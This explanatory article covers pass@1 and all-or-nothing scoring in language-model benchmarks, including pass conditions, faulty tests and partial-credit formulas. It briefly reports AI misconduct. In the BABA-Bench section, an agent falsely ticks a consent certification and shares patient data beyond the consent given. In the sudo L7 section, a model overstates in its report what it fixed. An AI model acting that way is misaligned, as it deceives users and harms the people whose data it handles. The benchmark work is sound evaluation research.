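# Pass@1 and all-or-nothing scoring in language-model benchmarks

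## What a pass@1 score measures

Pass@1 (read "pass at one") is the probability that an AI model completes a benchmark item correctly in a single attempt, averaged over all items. It is the usual headline score for language models on tests of programming and mathematics, and for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing work, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a pass@1 of 0.69 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 0.44. This means that, on average, Claude gets a task entirely right in about seven of ten attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in about four.

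An attempt must be entirely right to count, so one that gets most of a task right earns the same zero as one that gets nowhere. "Seven times in ten" is a probability, which nobody can observe directly, so it has to be estimated from runs. The figures above are based on eight runs of each model, while many published pass@1 figures are based on only one.

### Definition

An *item* is one question or task in a benchmark, such as a competition problem, a function to write, or a refund to process. An *attempt* is one complete try by a model at one item, including any reasoning and tool use before the final answer. A *run* is one pass through the whole benchmark, with one attempt at each item.

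A *grader* then marks each attempt. It may be an answer key, a person, another model, or a set of unit tests (short programs that call the model's code with known inputs and check what comes back). The grader applies a *pass condition*, the rule for what an attempt must do to pass, and gives a *binary score*, 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows introduced in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), has a strict pass condition. Its grader compares the final state of a database with the state the task required. The agent passes only if it made exactly the required changes and no incorrect extra ones. A crash or a failed call to the model's server also counts as a failure.

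Language models usually choose each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, weighted by how probable the model makes it. So the same model can pass an item on Monday and fail it on Tuesday with nothing changed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write this down as a weighted coin flip: for item $i$ there is a fixed but unknown chance $\rho_i$ that an attempt passes, and each attempt is an independent flip with that chance. Call $\rho_i$ the *per-item success probability*. For a benchmark of $M$ items,

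$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho_i .$$

Milletarì and Kundu stress that the probability $\rho_i$ is a property of an item together with a particular model, the software around the model, and the grader. Changing any of these may change $\rho_i$.

A pass@1 score also depends on the mix of tasks. In their example, a model succeeds with probability 0.2 on one kind of task and 0.8 on another. If three quarters of the tasks are the harder kind, the average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the proportions are reversed, the same model scores 0.65.

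### Origin in code generation

The score comes from research on programs that write code. Until about 2019, researchers mostly judged generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. The common measure was BLEU, a metric borrowed from machine translation that counts the short sequences of words an output shares with a reference text.

Resemblance to a reference program is a poor guide to whether code is correct. Programs that look different can do the same thing. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of `if (b)` and `if (b == true)`, which are equivalent when `b` is a true-or-false variable. One wrong character can also break a program that otherwise matches the reference. Kulal and colleagues therefore ran the generated programs, and accepted one only if it compiled and passed every test, including tests hidden from the system. Their dataset contained 18,356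 C++ programs with line-by-line descriptions in English. Their score was the share of programs the system got right within a budget of trials, which rose from about 25% for the system's first choice to 44.7% within 100 trials.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, showed that a program's resemblance to a reference solution can badly mislead as a measure of correctness. They gathered 10,000 Python problems with more than 130,000 test cases and scored the same outputs with BLEU, which measures resemblance, and by running the tests. On interview-level problems, a small version of GPT-2 had a BLEU score of 29.7 and the much larger GPT-Neo had 29.1, yet GPT-Neo's programs passed all the tests on 0.57% of those problems, against 0.33% for GPT-2. BLEU also rose as the problems got harder, while the share of correct programs fell.

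The name and the habit spread with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), in which OpenAI presented Codex, a model trained on public code. The paper introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem consists of the first line of a Python function, a description of what the function should do, and unit tests (7.7 on average). The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to public problems. With one sample per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval, and GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none. With 100 samples per problem, where a problem counted as solved if any sample passed, Codex reached 70.2%.

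The larger figure is pass@100, a different measure, which is generous because it assumes that someone can pick the working program out of the hundred.

Chen and colleagues also compared the BLEU scores of solutions that passed the tests with those of solutions to the same problem that failed, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023) found the same overlap in *VerilogEval*, which applies HumanEval's method to Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. *VerilogEval* replaces the unit tests with a simulator, which runs the generated circuit and a reference circuit on the same inputs and compares the outputs.

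### One name for several procedures

Pass@1 is a probability that evaluators have to estimate. The direct way is to have the model attempt each item $N$ times, count the passes $C_i$ on item $i$, and average the shares $C_i/N$ over all items. If $N$ is 1, every share is 0 or 1, and the estimate is the fraction of items that the model passed in one run.

Both versions aim at the same number. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, point out that the average of several single-run scores is exactly the pooled estimate. A single run is thus right on average, but any particular run can land high or low. They ran an open coding model called DeepSWE-preview ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs and feature requests. The ten scores ran from 28.8% to 32.4%, with a mean of 31.4%. Any one of the ten could have gone into a paper as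 "pass@1", and by their account most papers do report a single run, often without saying so. (How far this noise disturbs comparisons between models is a matter for a later section.)

The "1" causes some of the confusion because it refers to the number of attempts the score allows the model, not the number the evaluators made, which may be larger. Codex's 28.8% was described with the phrase "one sample per problem", but it was calculated from 200 samples per problem.

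Greedy decoding changes what pass@1 measures. The model always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. Engineers also call this temperature 0, where temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. In principle, a greedy attempt always produces the same output, so every $\rho_i$ is either 0 or 1 and one run is enough to determine the score. But greedy and sampled pass@1 describe different ways of using the model, so extra runs will not remove the difference between their scores.

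The gap between sampled and greedy scores can be large and can go either way. Bjarnason and colleagues reran DeepSWE-preview at temperature 0 with the same surrounding software, and its mean fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. The greedy runs ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%, because rounding and the way servers batch requests introduce small differences. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, measured a small reasoning model on six mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 53.6% with sampling and 38.7% with greedy decoding, which tends to make this model repeat itself endlessly. Part of that gap may come from the different length limits, which were 12,288 tokens for greedy answers and 32,768 for sampled ones. For checkpoints that they trained from another model of the same size, the two averages stayed within 1.7 points.

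Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling in other experiments. In *Entropy Regularization* (2026), it scored 0.571 against 0.524 for sampling on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with smaller gains on two mathematics benchmarks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reported 0.646 for greedy decoding and 0.615 for sampling on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It attributed the difference to sampling occasionally picking a worse token than the best one available.

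The name pass@1 has covered different procedures from the start. Chen and colleagues computed it at temperature 0.2 for Codex and at temperature 0 for Codex-S, a version with further training, because each setting suited its model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later replaced greedy decoding (temperature 0) with an average over sampled answers, using 64 per question on the smaller benchmarks and 16 or 8 on others. It reports that greedy answers repeated themselves too often and that scores varied widely between versions of the model in training. *PromptCoT 2.0* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used two procedures in a single evaluation, averaging 16 attempts per problem for mathematics and taking one attempt per problem for code. The choice is defensible, since a mathematics contest has only 30 problems and a single run is therefore a poor measure, and the paper states it openly. Still, pass@1 scores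 are hard to compare without knowing the temperature and number of attempts behind each one.

### Two compressions

Between what a model did and the score in the table, information disappears at two points: within each attempt, and across attempts.

*Within an attempt*, the grader turns degrees of correctness into 0 or 1. The APPS benchmark shows this neatly, because Hendrycks and colleagues reported a graded score beside the binary one. Suppose an item has $C$ tests, and let $x_c$ be 1 if the program passes test $c$ and 0 if it fails. The graded score is the average of the $x_c$, and the binary score is their product:

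$$\text{share of tests passed} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} x_c, \qquad \text{binary score} = \prod_{c=1}^{C} x_c .$$

A single zero among the $x_c$ barely changes an average over twenty tests, but it makes the product zero. On the introductory APPS problems, GPT-Neo passed 14.7% of the tests on average, but only 3.9% of its programs passed all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the graded score because the binary one might hide progress in models that were still weak. Chen and colleagues reported only the binary score on APPS because they thought the graded one was there just to reduce noise while pass rates were so low.

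Which model looks better can depend on the score used. Suppose a benchmark has four items with four requirements each, and each of two models gives the same results on every run. Model A meets three of the four requirements on every item. Model B meets all four on two items and two requirements on each of the others.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average share met | Items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
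| Model A | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 of 4 |
| Model B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 | 2 of 4 |

Each model meets 12 of the 16 requirements, but A has a pass@1 of 0 and B has 0.5. If the items are payments to send, B is better, because half of its payments arrive as they should and none of A's do. If the items are drafts that an editor will correct anyway, both models' drafts need four fixes in total. A's need one each, while two of B's need none and the other two need two each. In that case it is hard to say that A is worse, let alone that it deserves a zero.

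A single run records only whether the model passed each problem on one attempt, so it doesn't show how likely the model was to pass. Chen and colleagues give three example HumanEval problems that Codex has a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 probability of passing with one sample. In about 74% of single runs, Codex would pass the first problem and fail the other two. The results would then be the same for the second problem, which it solves about one time in six, and the third, which it solves one time in two hundred.

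Add a model C to the invented benchmark. On every item, C meets all four requirements half the time and two of the four otherwise. Its average share of requirements met is again 0.75, and its pass@1 is 0.5, the same as B's. But where B passes two items in every run, C passes exactly two in only 6 runs out of 16. In 4 runs out of 16 it passes one item, in another 4 it passes three, and once in 16 runs it passes all four and looks perfect. (It is just as likely to pass none.)

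More runs fix the second loss. After fifty runs, C's score will be close to 0.5, and the item-by-item record will show that B and C succeed in different ways, which matters to anyone who needs the same job done right every time. Extra runs don't help with the first loss, because Model A scores 0 in every run, and no number of binary scores would reveal that it missed only one requirement each time. Finding that out requires going back to the attempts and marking them differently.

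### What the binary score does well

A pass@1 of 0.69 means that the model passes 69% of tasks on average when given one attempt at each, and this meaning holds across benchmarks as long as their pass conditions are sensible. An average share of requirements met is harder to interpret, because 0.75 could come from a model that completes three quarters of its tasks or from one that completes none but meets three quarters of the requirements on each.

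All-or-nothing scoring also takes little work once the grader exists. Nobody has to decide how much a half-right answer is worth, and a computer can mark thousands of attempts without supervision. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to describe in English what a piece of code does, they had to mark the outputs by hand because unit tests can't check a description. This took so long that they marked only 10 samples per problem, 1,640 in all, compared with 200 per problem in the code experiments. They still marked each description pass or fail, so the time saved in the code experiments came from having tests to run, and tests most readily give an all-or-nothing mark.

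The best argument for the score is that it often matches what people want. Programmers already decide whether to accept new code by running tests on it, as Chen and colleagues note, and they would consider a function that fails on one input in twenty broken rather than 95% correct. Scoring a single attempt is justified in a similar way, because someone using a code-completion tool has usually written no tests for the code they are about to receive and wants one suggestion rather than a hundred to sort through. Milletarì and Kundu make the same case for agents, since a user expects the task done without having to ask again, and every retry on a long task takes time and computing power. The argument depends on the premise that only a complete solution is useful. That is true of a bank transfer, but mostly false of a literature review or a first draft of a contract, because a person can finish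 something that is nearly right.

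## Deciding what counts as a pass

Somebody has to write the list of requirements that determines whether a solution is complete. An agent that books the right flight but the wrong seat has completed the task only if the list omits seats. A pass condition consists of this list and a rule about which requirements an attempt may miss. Benchmarks published in 2026 differ widely on both, so the same work could pass one benchmark and fail another.

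### The arithmetic of a strict pass

The strictest rule allows no misses, so the binary score is the product of the checks $x_c$, as with the tests in APPS. If an item has $n$ independent checks, and $p_c$ is the probability of meeting check $c$, the probability of a pass is a product too:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_{c=1}^{n} p_c , \qquad \text{or } p^n \text{ when every } p_c = p .$$

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that independently meets each check 95% of the time passes about 60% of items with 10 checks (0.95¹⁰) and about 36% of items with 20 (0.95²⁰). In both cases it meets 95% of checks on average. To pass 90% of the 20-check items, it would need to meet each check about 99.5% of the time.

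Adding a requirement can only lower a strict score or leave it unchanged. Splitting one requirement into two doesn't affect the score, because both halves had to hold anyway. This is a small advantage over scores based on the share of requirements met, which can change when someone splits a requirement.

Real checks are rarely independent. A model that misreads the question will probably miss many of them at once, which raises the pass rate for a given per-check rate because the misses are concentrated in fewer attempts. Suppose a model misreads 4% of items and misses every check on them, and on the other 96% meets each check independently with probability 0.99. It meets each check about 95% of the time overall, but passes about 78% of the 20-check items, compared with 36% if all the checks were independent. Correlation can also lower the pass rate. A model that misses exactly one of the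 20 checks on every attempt, each equally often, also meets each check 95% of the time, but it never passes. The pass rate can't be higher than the rate for the hardest check, or lower than 1 minus the sum of the miss rates.

Results in *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) suggest that errors cluster strongly within problems. Eleven models each had one attempt at the benchmark's 205 problems in financial risk management. Among the shorter problems, the models passed 64.9% of those with one to three outputs and 47.1% of those with ten or more. The fall would be much steeper if each output were right or wrong independently. Even if every problem in the first group had three outputs, a 64.9% pass rate would imply about 87% accuracy per output, and ten independent outputs at that rate would all be right only 24% of the time. Part of the clustering comes from pooling strong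 and weak models, whose overall pass rates range from 90.2% down to 6.3%. The comparison is also rough because the output counts include some that nobody grades, and the problems differ in other ways.

### Which requirements can fail an attempt

RiskReason uses the strict rule. One of its longer problems requires eleven quantities, from the loss on a bond portfolio to the new equity a bank needs to get back under its leverage limit, and GPT-6 Astra passed by getting all eleven right. The only error allowed in a passing answer is a numerical difference within the grader's tolerance. The grader can also record "partial", "near" or "fail_close", but only "pass" counts towards the score. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 185 of the 205 problems. Yousefi and colleagues don't report an average with partial credit, and they warn that the intermediate grades don't measure how serious an error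 is.

Other benchmarks fail an attempt only if it misses an important requirement. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 software engineering tasks from the data company Surge AI, with 1,287 criteria in all. Each criterion, apart from some for extra credit, has a severity: crux (the point of the task), critical (missing it sinks the work), major (missing it may sink the work) or minor. An attempt passes if it meets every crux and critical criterion for its task, even if it misses all the others. There are 374 crux and critical criteria, or about six per task. This rule is lenient, since missing any one of the 632 major criteria may also sink the work.

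The score depends heavily on which criteria can fail an attempt. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a pass rate of 52.2%. If six or so independent checks decided each task, the model would be meeting each one about 90% of the time. If all of the roughly twenty ordinary criteria per task had to hold at that rate, the pass rate would be around 12%. Correlation between criteria would make the drop smaller, so 12% is only a rough guide. Heiner and colleagues could calculate the true figure without regrading anything, because the grader gives a verdict on every criterion without seeing its severity. Their software also calculates a score with partial credit, but the public leaderboard shows only the pass rate.

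More than half of the 374 decisive criteria concern something other than whether the code works. In one task, the user asks the model to make a dataset's fraud labels trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it opened its report by saying it had fixed the labeling when known problems remained, and it failed. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed and explained what it couldn't fix without the actual data.

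Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, also fail an attempt only if it misses a critical requirement, and they publish partial-credit scores for the same responses. In their 28 tasks, models prepare inputs for programs that simulate particle collisions, or interpret the outputs. A small mistake can ruin a simulation without causing an error message. For instance, if a model enters the total collision energy as the energy of each beam, the program runs normally at the wrong energy. The highest partial-credit score among failing responses was 0.96, and the lowest among passing responses was 0.79.

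Different models rank first by tasks passed and by average score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed the most tasks, 20 of 28, with an average score of 0.934, while GPT-4.1 passed 19 and had the highest average, 0.945. The gap is too small to mean much, but there are larger reversals further down the rankings. Qwen3.5 35B averaged 0.755 and passed 8 tasks, while Falcon 3 10B averaged 0.685 and passed 11. Even this is suggestive at best, since Singh and Vempati found that a model's pass count could vary by as much as three between repeated runs.

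*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) requires good conduct as well as a good outcome. Its agents help simulated patients obtain care, such as a new walker, by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. To pass, an agent must reach every required outcome, have permission for each protected action, use only facts it has confirmed with a source, and do nothing the scenario prohibits. Software checks each action as the agent takes it. Fourteen models attempted each of 47 scenarios three times, for 1,974 attempts in all. They reached every required outcome in 921 attempts and met all four conditions in 667, so a grader that checked only outcomes would have passed 254 attempts that *BABA-Bench* failed.

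| Model | Reached all outcomes | Met all four conditions | Share of outcome-complete attempts that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 48.9% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3% | 49.6% | 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.6% | 32.6% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 14% |

Claude Opus 5 leads by more than 15 points when a pass depends only on outcomes, but ties with Grok 4.6 when it also depends on conduct. The same change drops Kimi K3 from fourth place to a tie for seventh. With only 47 scenarios, the uncertainty is large, and the best model isn't significantly ahead of the next five on the strict measure.

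In one scenario, a patient wants a mobility scooter. Sixteen attempts reached every outcome, but none passed because all sixteen included the same false statement on a consent form. In one, Claude Opus 5 ticked a box certifying that the patient had reviewed when the consent would expire and how to revoke it, though it had never asked. It later gave the patient's date of birth and insurance number to a wheelchair clinic, citing a consent that covered only the primary care office. The patient would have agreed to both if asked, so the model could have completed the task honestly.

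Even under this rule, an agent can pass while breaking any of another 134 rules of conduct in the scenarios. Vasudevan and colleagues leave these out of the score because they call for a judgment about the conversation, so software can't check them. An agent can also take a long and clumsy route without penalty if it stays within 150 actions.

### Small rules that move the score

A pass condition also depends on details that are rarely reported with the score, such as numerical tolerance. One RiskReason problem involves calculating the average true range, a measure of how far a price moves in a typical period. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 50.27 and the reference is about 50.81, a difference of 1.1%, so the answer would pass with a 2% tolerance but fail with a 1% tolerance. Claude's arithmetic was correct, but it used a simple average where the reference uses another standard smoothing method.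 Yousefi and colleagues concede that the problem needs to specify which method to use.

A grader has to find the answer in the model's text before it can mark it. Singh and Vempati compared two ways of asking for the same simulation. The model either wrote commands in the program's own language or filled in named fields in JSON, a standard data format, which ordinary software then turned into commands. Their grader removed any surrounding text or formatting from the JSON answers before marking them, but marked the command answers as written. On 85 pairs of responses from locally run models, the JSON version passed 72 times and the command version twice. When they removed the formatting from both, the counts were 72 and 11. When they removed it from neither, JSON still did better, but its passes fell to 20, while the command version passed twice.

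Failures to extract an answer can also look like changes in a model's ability. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) asked models to return programs inside JSON, where a line break can arrive as a backslash followed by the letter "n". Pass rates fall almost to zero if the grader doesn't convert these back to line breaks. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and asked for the answer on a specific final line. About a quarter of the answers lacked that line after the first stage of training, but only 2.5% did after a second stage, which used reinforcement learning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos look for the requested line first, search the rest of the text if it is missing, and report how often that happens. If they had graded only the final line, much of the improvement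 in formatting would have looked like an improvement in reasoning.

Then there are attempts with no usable result. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 pass, 40 fail and 10 time out. If timeouts count as failures, its score is 50%. If they leave the denominator, its score is 50/90, or about 56%. Practice varies:

- Thinkingbox counts technical failures against the model.
- RiskReason leaves missing results out. GPT-6 Astra has one, so its score is 180/204 (88.2%) instead of 180/205 (87.8%).
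- HEPToolBench and BABA-Bench repeat attempts that fail for technical reasons.
- sudo L7 repeats attempts that end in an error or reach the five-hour time limit, and leaves them out if no repeat gives a valid grade.

Repeating an attempt after a server outage is reasonable, because the outage doesn't reflect the model's ability. Repeating one after a five-hour timeout is harder to justify. The agent may have got stuck, and the repeat gives it a second chance that it wouldn't have in real use, where a user would still be waiting. Reaching an output limit is treated more strictly. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached its limit of 16,384 tokens in the middle of a RiskReason answer, the result remained a non-pass.

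Whether a refusal counts as a failure can depend on whether it comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. Singh and Vempati mark every completed response as it stands, so a model that declined in words would fail. But when a provider's server rejected four requests before the model had written anything, they repeated the requests. Under rules like these, a block by a filter may not lower the score.

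### Faulty checks

Even when a pass condition is sensible, the checks that implement it may test the wrong thing. Checks that reject correct work make models look worse than they are, and checks that accept faulty work make them look better. A benchmark can easily contain both errors.

In SWE-bench Verified, the model sees a description of a software issue and the code from before the fix. Its change must pass tests that it never sees, some of which come from the original human fix. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems and keep 500 that seemed fair. Scores later stalled at around 80%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

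The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a problem from the pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that calls the function something else crashes the tests. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One problem from the sympy project describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

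The faulty problems amount to about 16% of the whole benchmark. The best published score was then 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining failures. But some models had passed problems that should have been nearly impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it took the parameter from memorized release notes for the software, so the problem tested memory rather than programming. OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that were too lenient.

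OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks) and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%), which OpenAI summarizes as about 30%. The faults were of four types: overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that covered too little of the requested feature.

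The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If between 27% and 34% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score between 66% and 73%. So at least 8 to 14 points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Models presumably passed these because the tests were lenient or because the models guessed or remembered the hidden details. Neither of OpenAI's reviews looked beyond the 286 flagged tasks, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the full set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. That count excludes tasks whose tests were too easy to pass.

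Lenient tests are harder to notice because people rarely investigate a pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) showed that HumanEval, the classic case, had so few tests per problem that a significant amount of wrong code passed. The paper introduced HumanEval+, which keeps the same problems but adds many more test inputs, some generated by a language model and others made by altering existing inputs. Jadhav and colleagues put the new total at about 764 tests per problem. Under the product rule, the new tests add more factors $x_c$ to each item's score, and programs that had passed by luck now fail because at least one factor is zero.

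Adding tests doesn't help when tests can't detect the problem. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, asked software project maintainers to review changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The changes were written by agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in such decisions. METR doesn't treat this as a hard limit on the agents' ability, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after reviewer feedback, as a human programmer would.

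FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, bases a pass on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, from June 2026, reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build the 150 tasks, at about 40 hours per task. They marked some criteria as blockers, which a change must meet for them to accept it. An attempt passes if it meets every blocker. It also gets a weighted score across the whole rubric, which drops to zero if it fails any blocker. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists criteria that include correct behavior, not breaking existing features, clean style and following the project's conventions. Cognition reports a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

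FrontierCode 2.0, which followed in October 2026, gives more weight to thoroughness. Heiner and colleagues describe this as meeting unstated requirements that an agent should infer from the instructions and the existing code. Maintainers expect much the same from a colleague. But it also brings back a risk seen in the SWE-bench audits, where models failed hidden tests because they hadn't guessed unstated requirements. Testing for an unstated requirement is fair only if a competent engineer could have worked it out, and only people who know the project can settle that.

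Graders also disagree about whether an attempt meets a rubric's criteria. In a study for sudo L7, a second engineer agreed with the first on 85% of 293 verdicts on single criteria, and three AI graders did about as well. If such disagreements were independent, two engineers judging six critical criteria would agree on all six only 38% of the time. They would agree more often on the overall result, because two people can fail the same attempt for different reasons. But the 85% may overstate agreement, since the engineers saw the AI graders' verdict whenever all three agreed.

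### When one missed requirement matters

The case for strict scoring is that a nearly correct answer is often useless. On one of RiskReason's long problems, for example, a small model called DianJin-R1-7B got 24 of 25 fields right. Its one error was the amount the company was allowed to pay out, which it gave as $2.4 million instead of $0.4 million. A company that acted on this answer would pay out six times the permitted sum. The strict rule fairly gives the answer a zero, while a score based on the share of correct fields would give it 96%.

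On another long problem, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two Gemini models got the main figures for borrowing and cash right, but they also scored zero because some of their descriptions of events were missing or differed from the reference. A bank could have used those figures, so the share of correct fields would be the better guide here than the strict rule, which gives no credit for them.

Neither score distinguishes the two cases, because both treat all fields alike. A rule like that of sudo L7 or HEPToolBench could distinguish them by making the payout critical and the descriptions optional. This design comes closest of the three to measuring usefulness, but someone has to know in advance which requirements matter, and that depends on who will use the answer. An auditor reconstructing what happened at the bank would need the event descriptions, and might reasonably fail an answer without them.

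## Partial credit and how it compares with pass or fail

Partial credit is a mark between 0 and 1 for an attempt that meets some requirements and misses others. Benchmarks use several methods to value incomplete work, and the choice of method can change which model ranks higher.

### Formulas for credit

As before, let $x_c$ be 1 if an attempt meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $a$ be the number of requirements it meets out of $n$. *Proportional credit* is the share of requirements met, $a/n$, like the graded score in APPS.

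*Weighted credit* gives each requirement a weight $w_c$, so that important ones count for more:

$$\text{weighted credit} = \frac{\sum_c w_c x_c}{\sum_c w_c} .$$

*Convex credit* depends only on how many requirements the attempt meets, but each further one earns at least as much as the one before, and the last earns the most. If $f(a)$ is the mark for meeting $a$ requirements, then $f(0)=0$, $f(n)=1$, and

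$$f(a+1)-f(a) \;\ge\; f(a)-f(a-1) \quad \text{for } a = 1, \dots, n-1 .$$

Proportional credit gives equal credit for every step, while all-or-nothing scoring gives the whole mark for the last step. Convex schemes lie between these extremes, so they never give an incomplete answer more than its proportional share.

Some schemes also subtract marks for errors. If $y_e$ is 1 when the attempt makes error $e$, and $v_e$ is the penalty for it, then

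$$\text{credit with penalties} = \frac{\sum_c w_c x_c - \sum_e v_e y_e}{\sum_c w_c} .$$

A perfect attempt still scores 1 and an empty one scores 0, but a bad one can score below 0 unless the evaluators make 0 the minimum.

Suppose an answer meets three of four requirements. Proportional credit gives it 0.75. Weighted credit gives it 0.5 if the unmet requirement carries half the total weight. If all four requirements count equally but the answer also contains an error with a 0.25 deduction, it again earns 0.5. All-or-nothing scoring gives it 0.

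### Two scores from the same verdicts

A benchmark that records a verdict on every requirement can calculate both kinds of score without marking anything again. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, give formulas for both. Their 522 tasks test what a model can infer from an image or video, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. An AI grader marks each answer against one or more criteria, 723 in all. Let $x_{itc}$ be the verdict on criterion $c$ for attempt $t$ at item $i$, with $M$ items, $N$ attempts at each, and $n_i$ criteria for item $i$. Then

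$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\prod_{c=1}^{n_i} x_{itc}, \qquad \text{rubric score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{c=1}^{n_i} x_{itc} .$$

If a model attempts an item with two criteria three times, and meets both criteria on the first attempt, one on the second and neither on the third, the item's average score is 1/3 under pass@1 and 1/2 under the rubric.

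In one of the videos, a woman in a workshop takes objects from other workers, and the model has to explain why. She inspects each object and hands it back. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's agent software Codex, answered that she was an inspector checking the pieces but did not mention that she returned them. It scored 0.5 under the rubric and 0 under binary scoring.

Guo and colleagues publish only pass@1 results, which range from 21.0% for the last model to 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra, with people at 93.1%. Rubric scores, which give partial credit, can't differ much from these because most tasks have few criteria. On the 71.5% of tasks with a single criterion, the two scores are identical. The other 149 or so tasks have about 350 criteria in total, an average of 2.3 each. Even if a model missed exactly one criterion on every attempt at those tasks, its rubric score would be only about 16 points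 above its pass@1. For GPT-6 Astra, a gap of about 7 points is more plausible, if it fails those tasks as often as the rest and earns half credit when it fails. Differences of this size could reverse the order of GPT-6.1 Sol (46.6%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (44.6%), but they couldn't bring the last model close to the first.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports both average marks and pass rates for mathematical proofs. In the study, 48 experts marked five models' proofs of 272 university-level problems. Each proof got 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and passed if it got at least 0.9. Across all the proofs, the average mark was 0.795 and the pass rate was 67.7%. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 0.91 and passed 86.4%, while GPT-5 Pro averaged 0.84 and passed 76.8%, so Gemini ranks above GPT-5 Pro on both scores. The gap between the two scores is much wider where a model is weak.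 In graph theory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.50 but passed only 15.8% of the problems, or 3 out of 19.

### Vietnam's convex marking scheme

Vietnam's national high school graduation exam, which 1.13 million candidates took in 2025, uses convex credit. Since a reform that year, exams in most subjects have included questions with four statements, each of which the candidate must mark true or false. A candidate earns 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points for getting zero, one, two, three or four statements right. The fourth correct answer therefore adds as much as the first three together. Four such questions make up 4 of the exam's 10 points.

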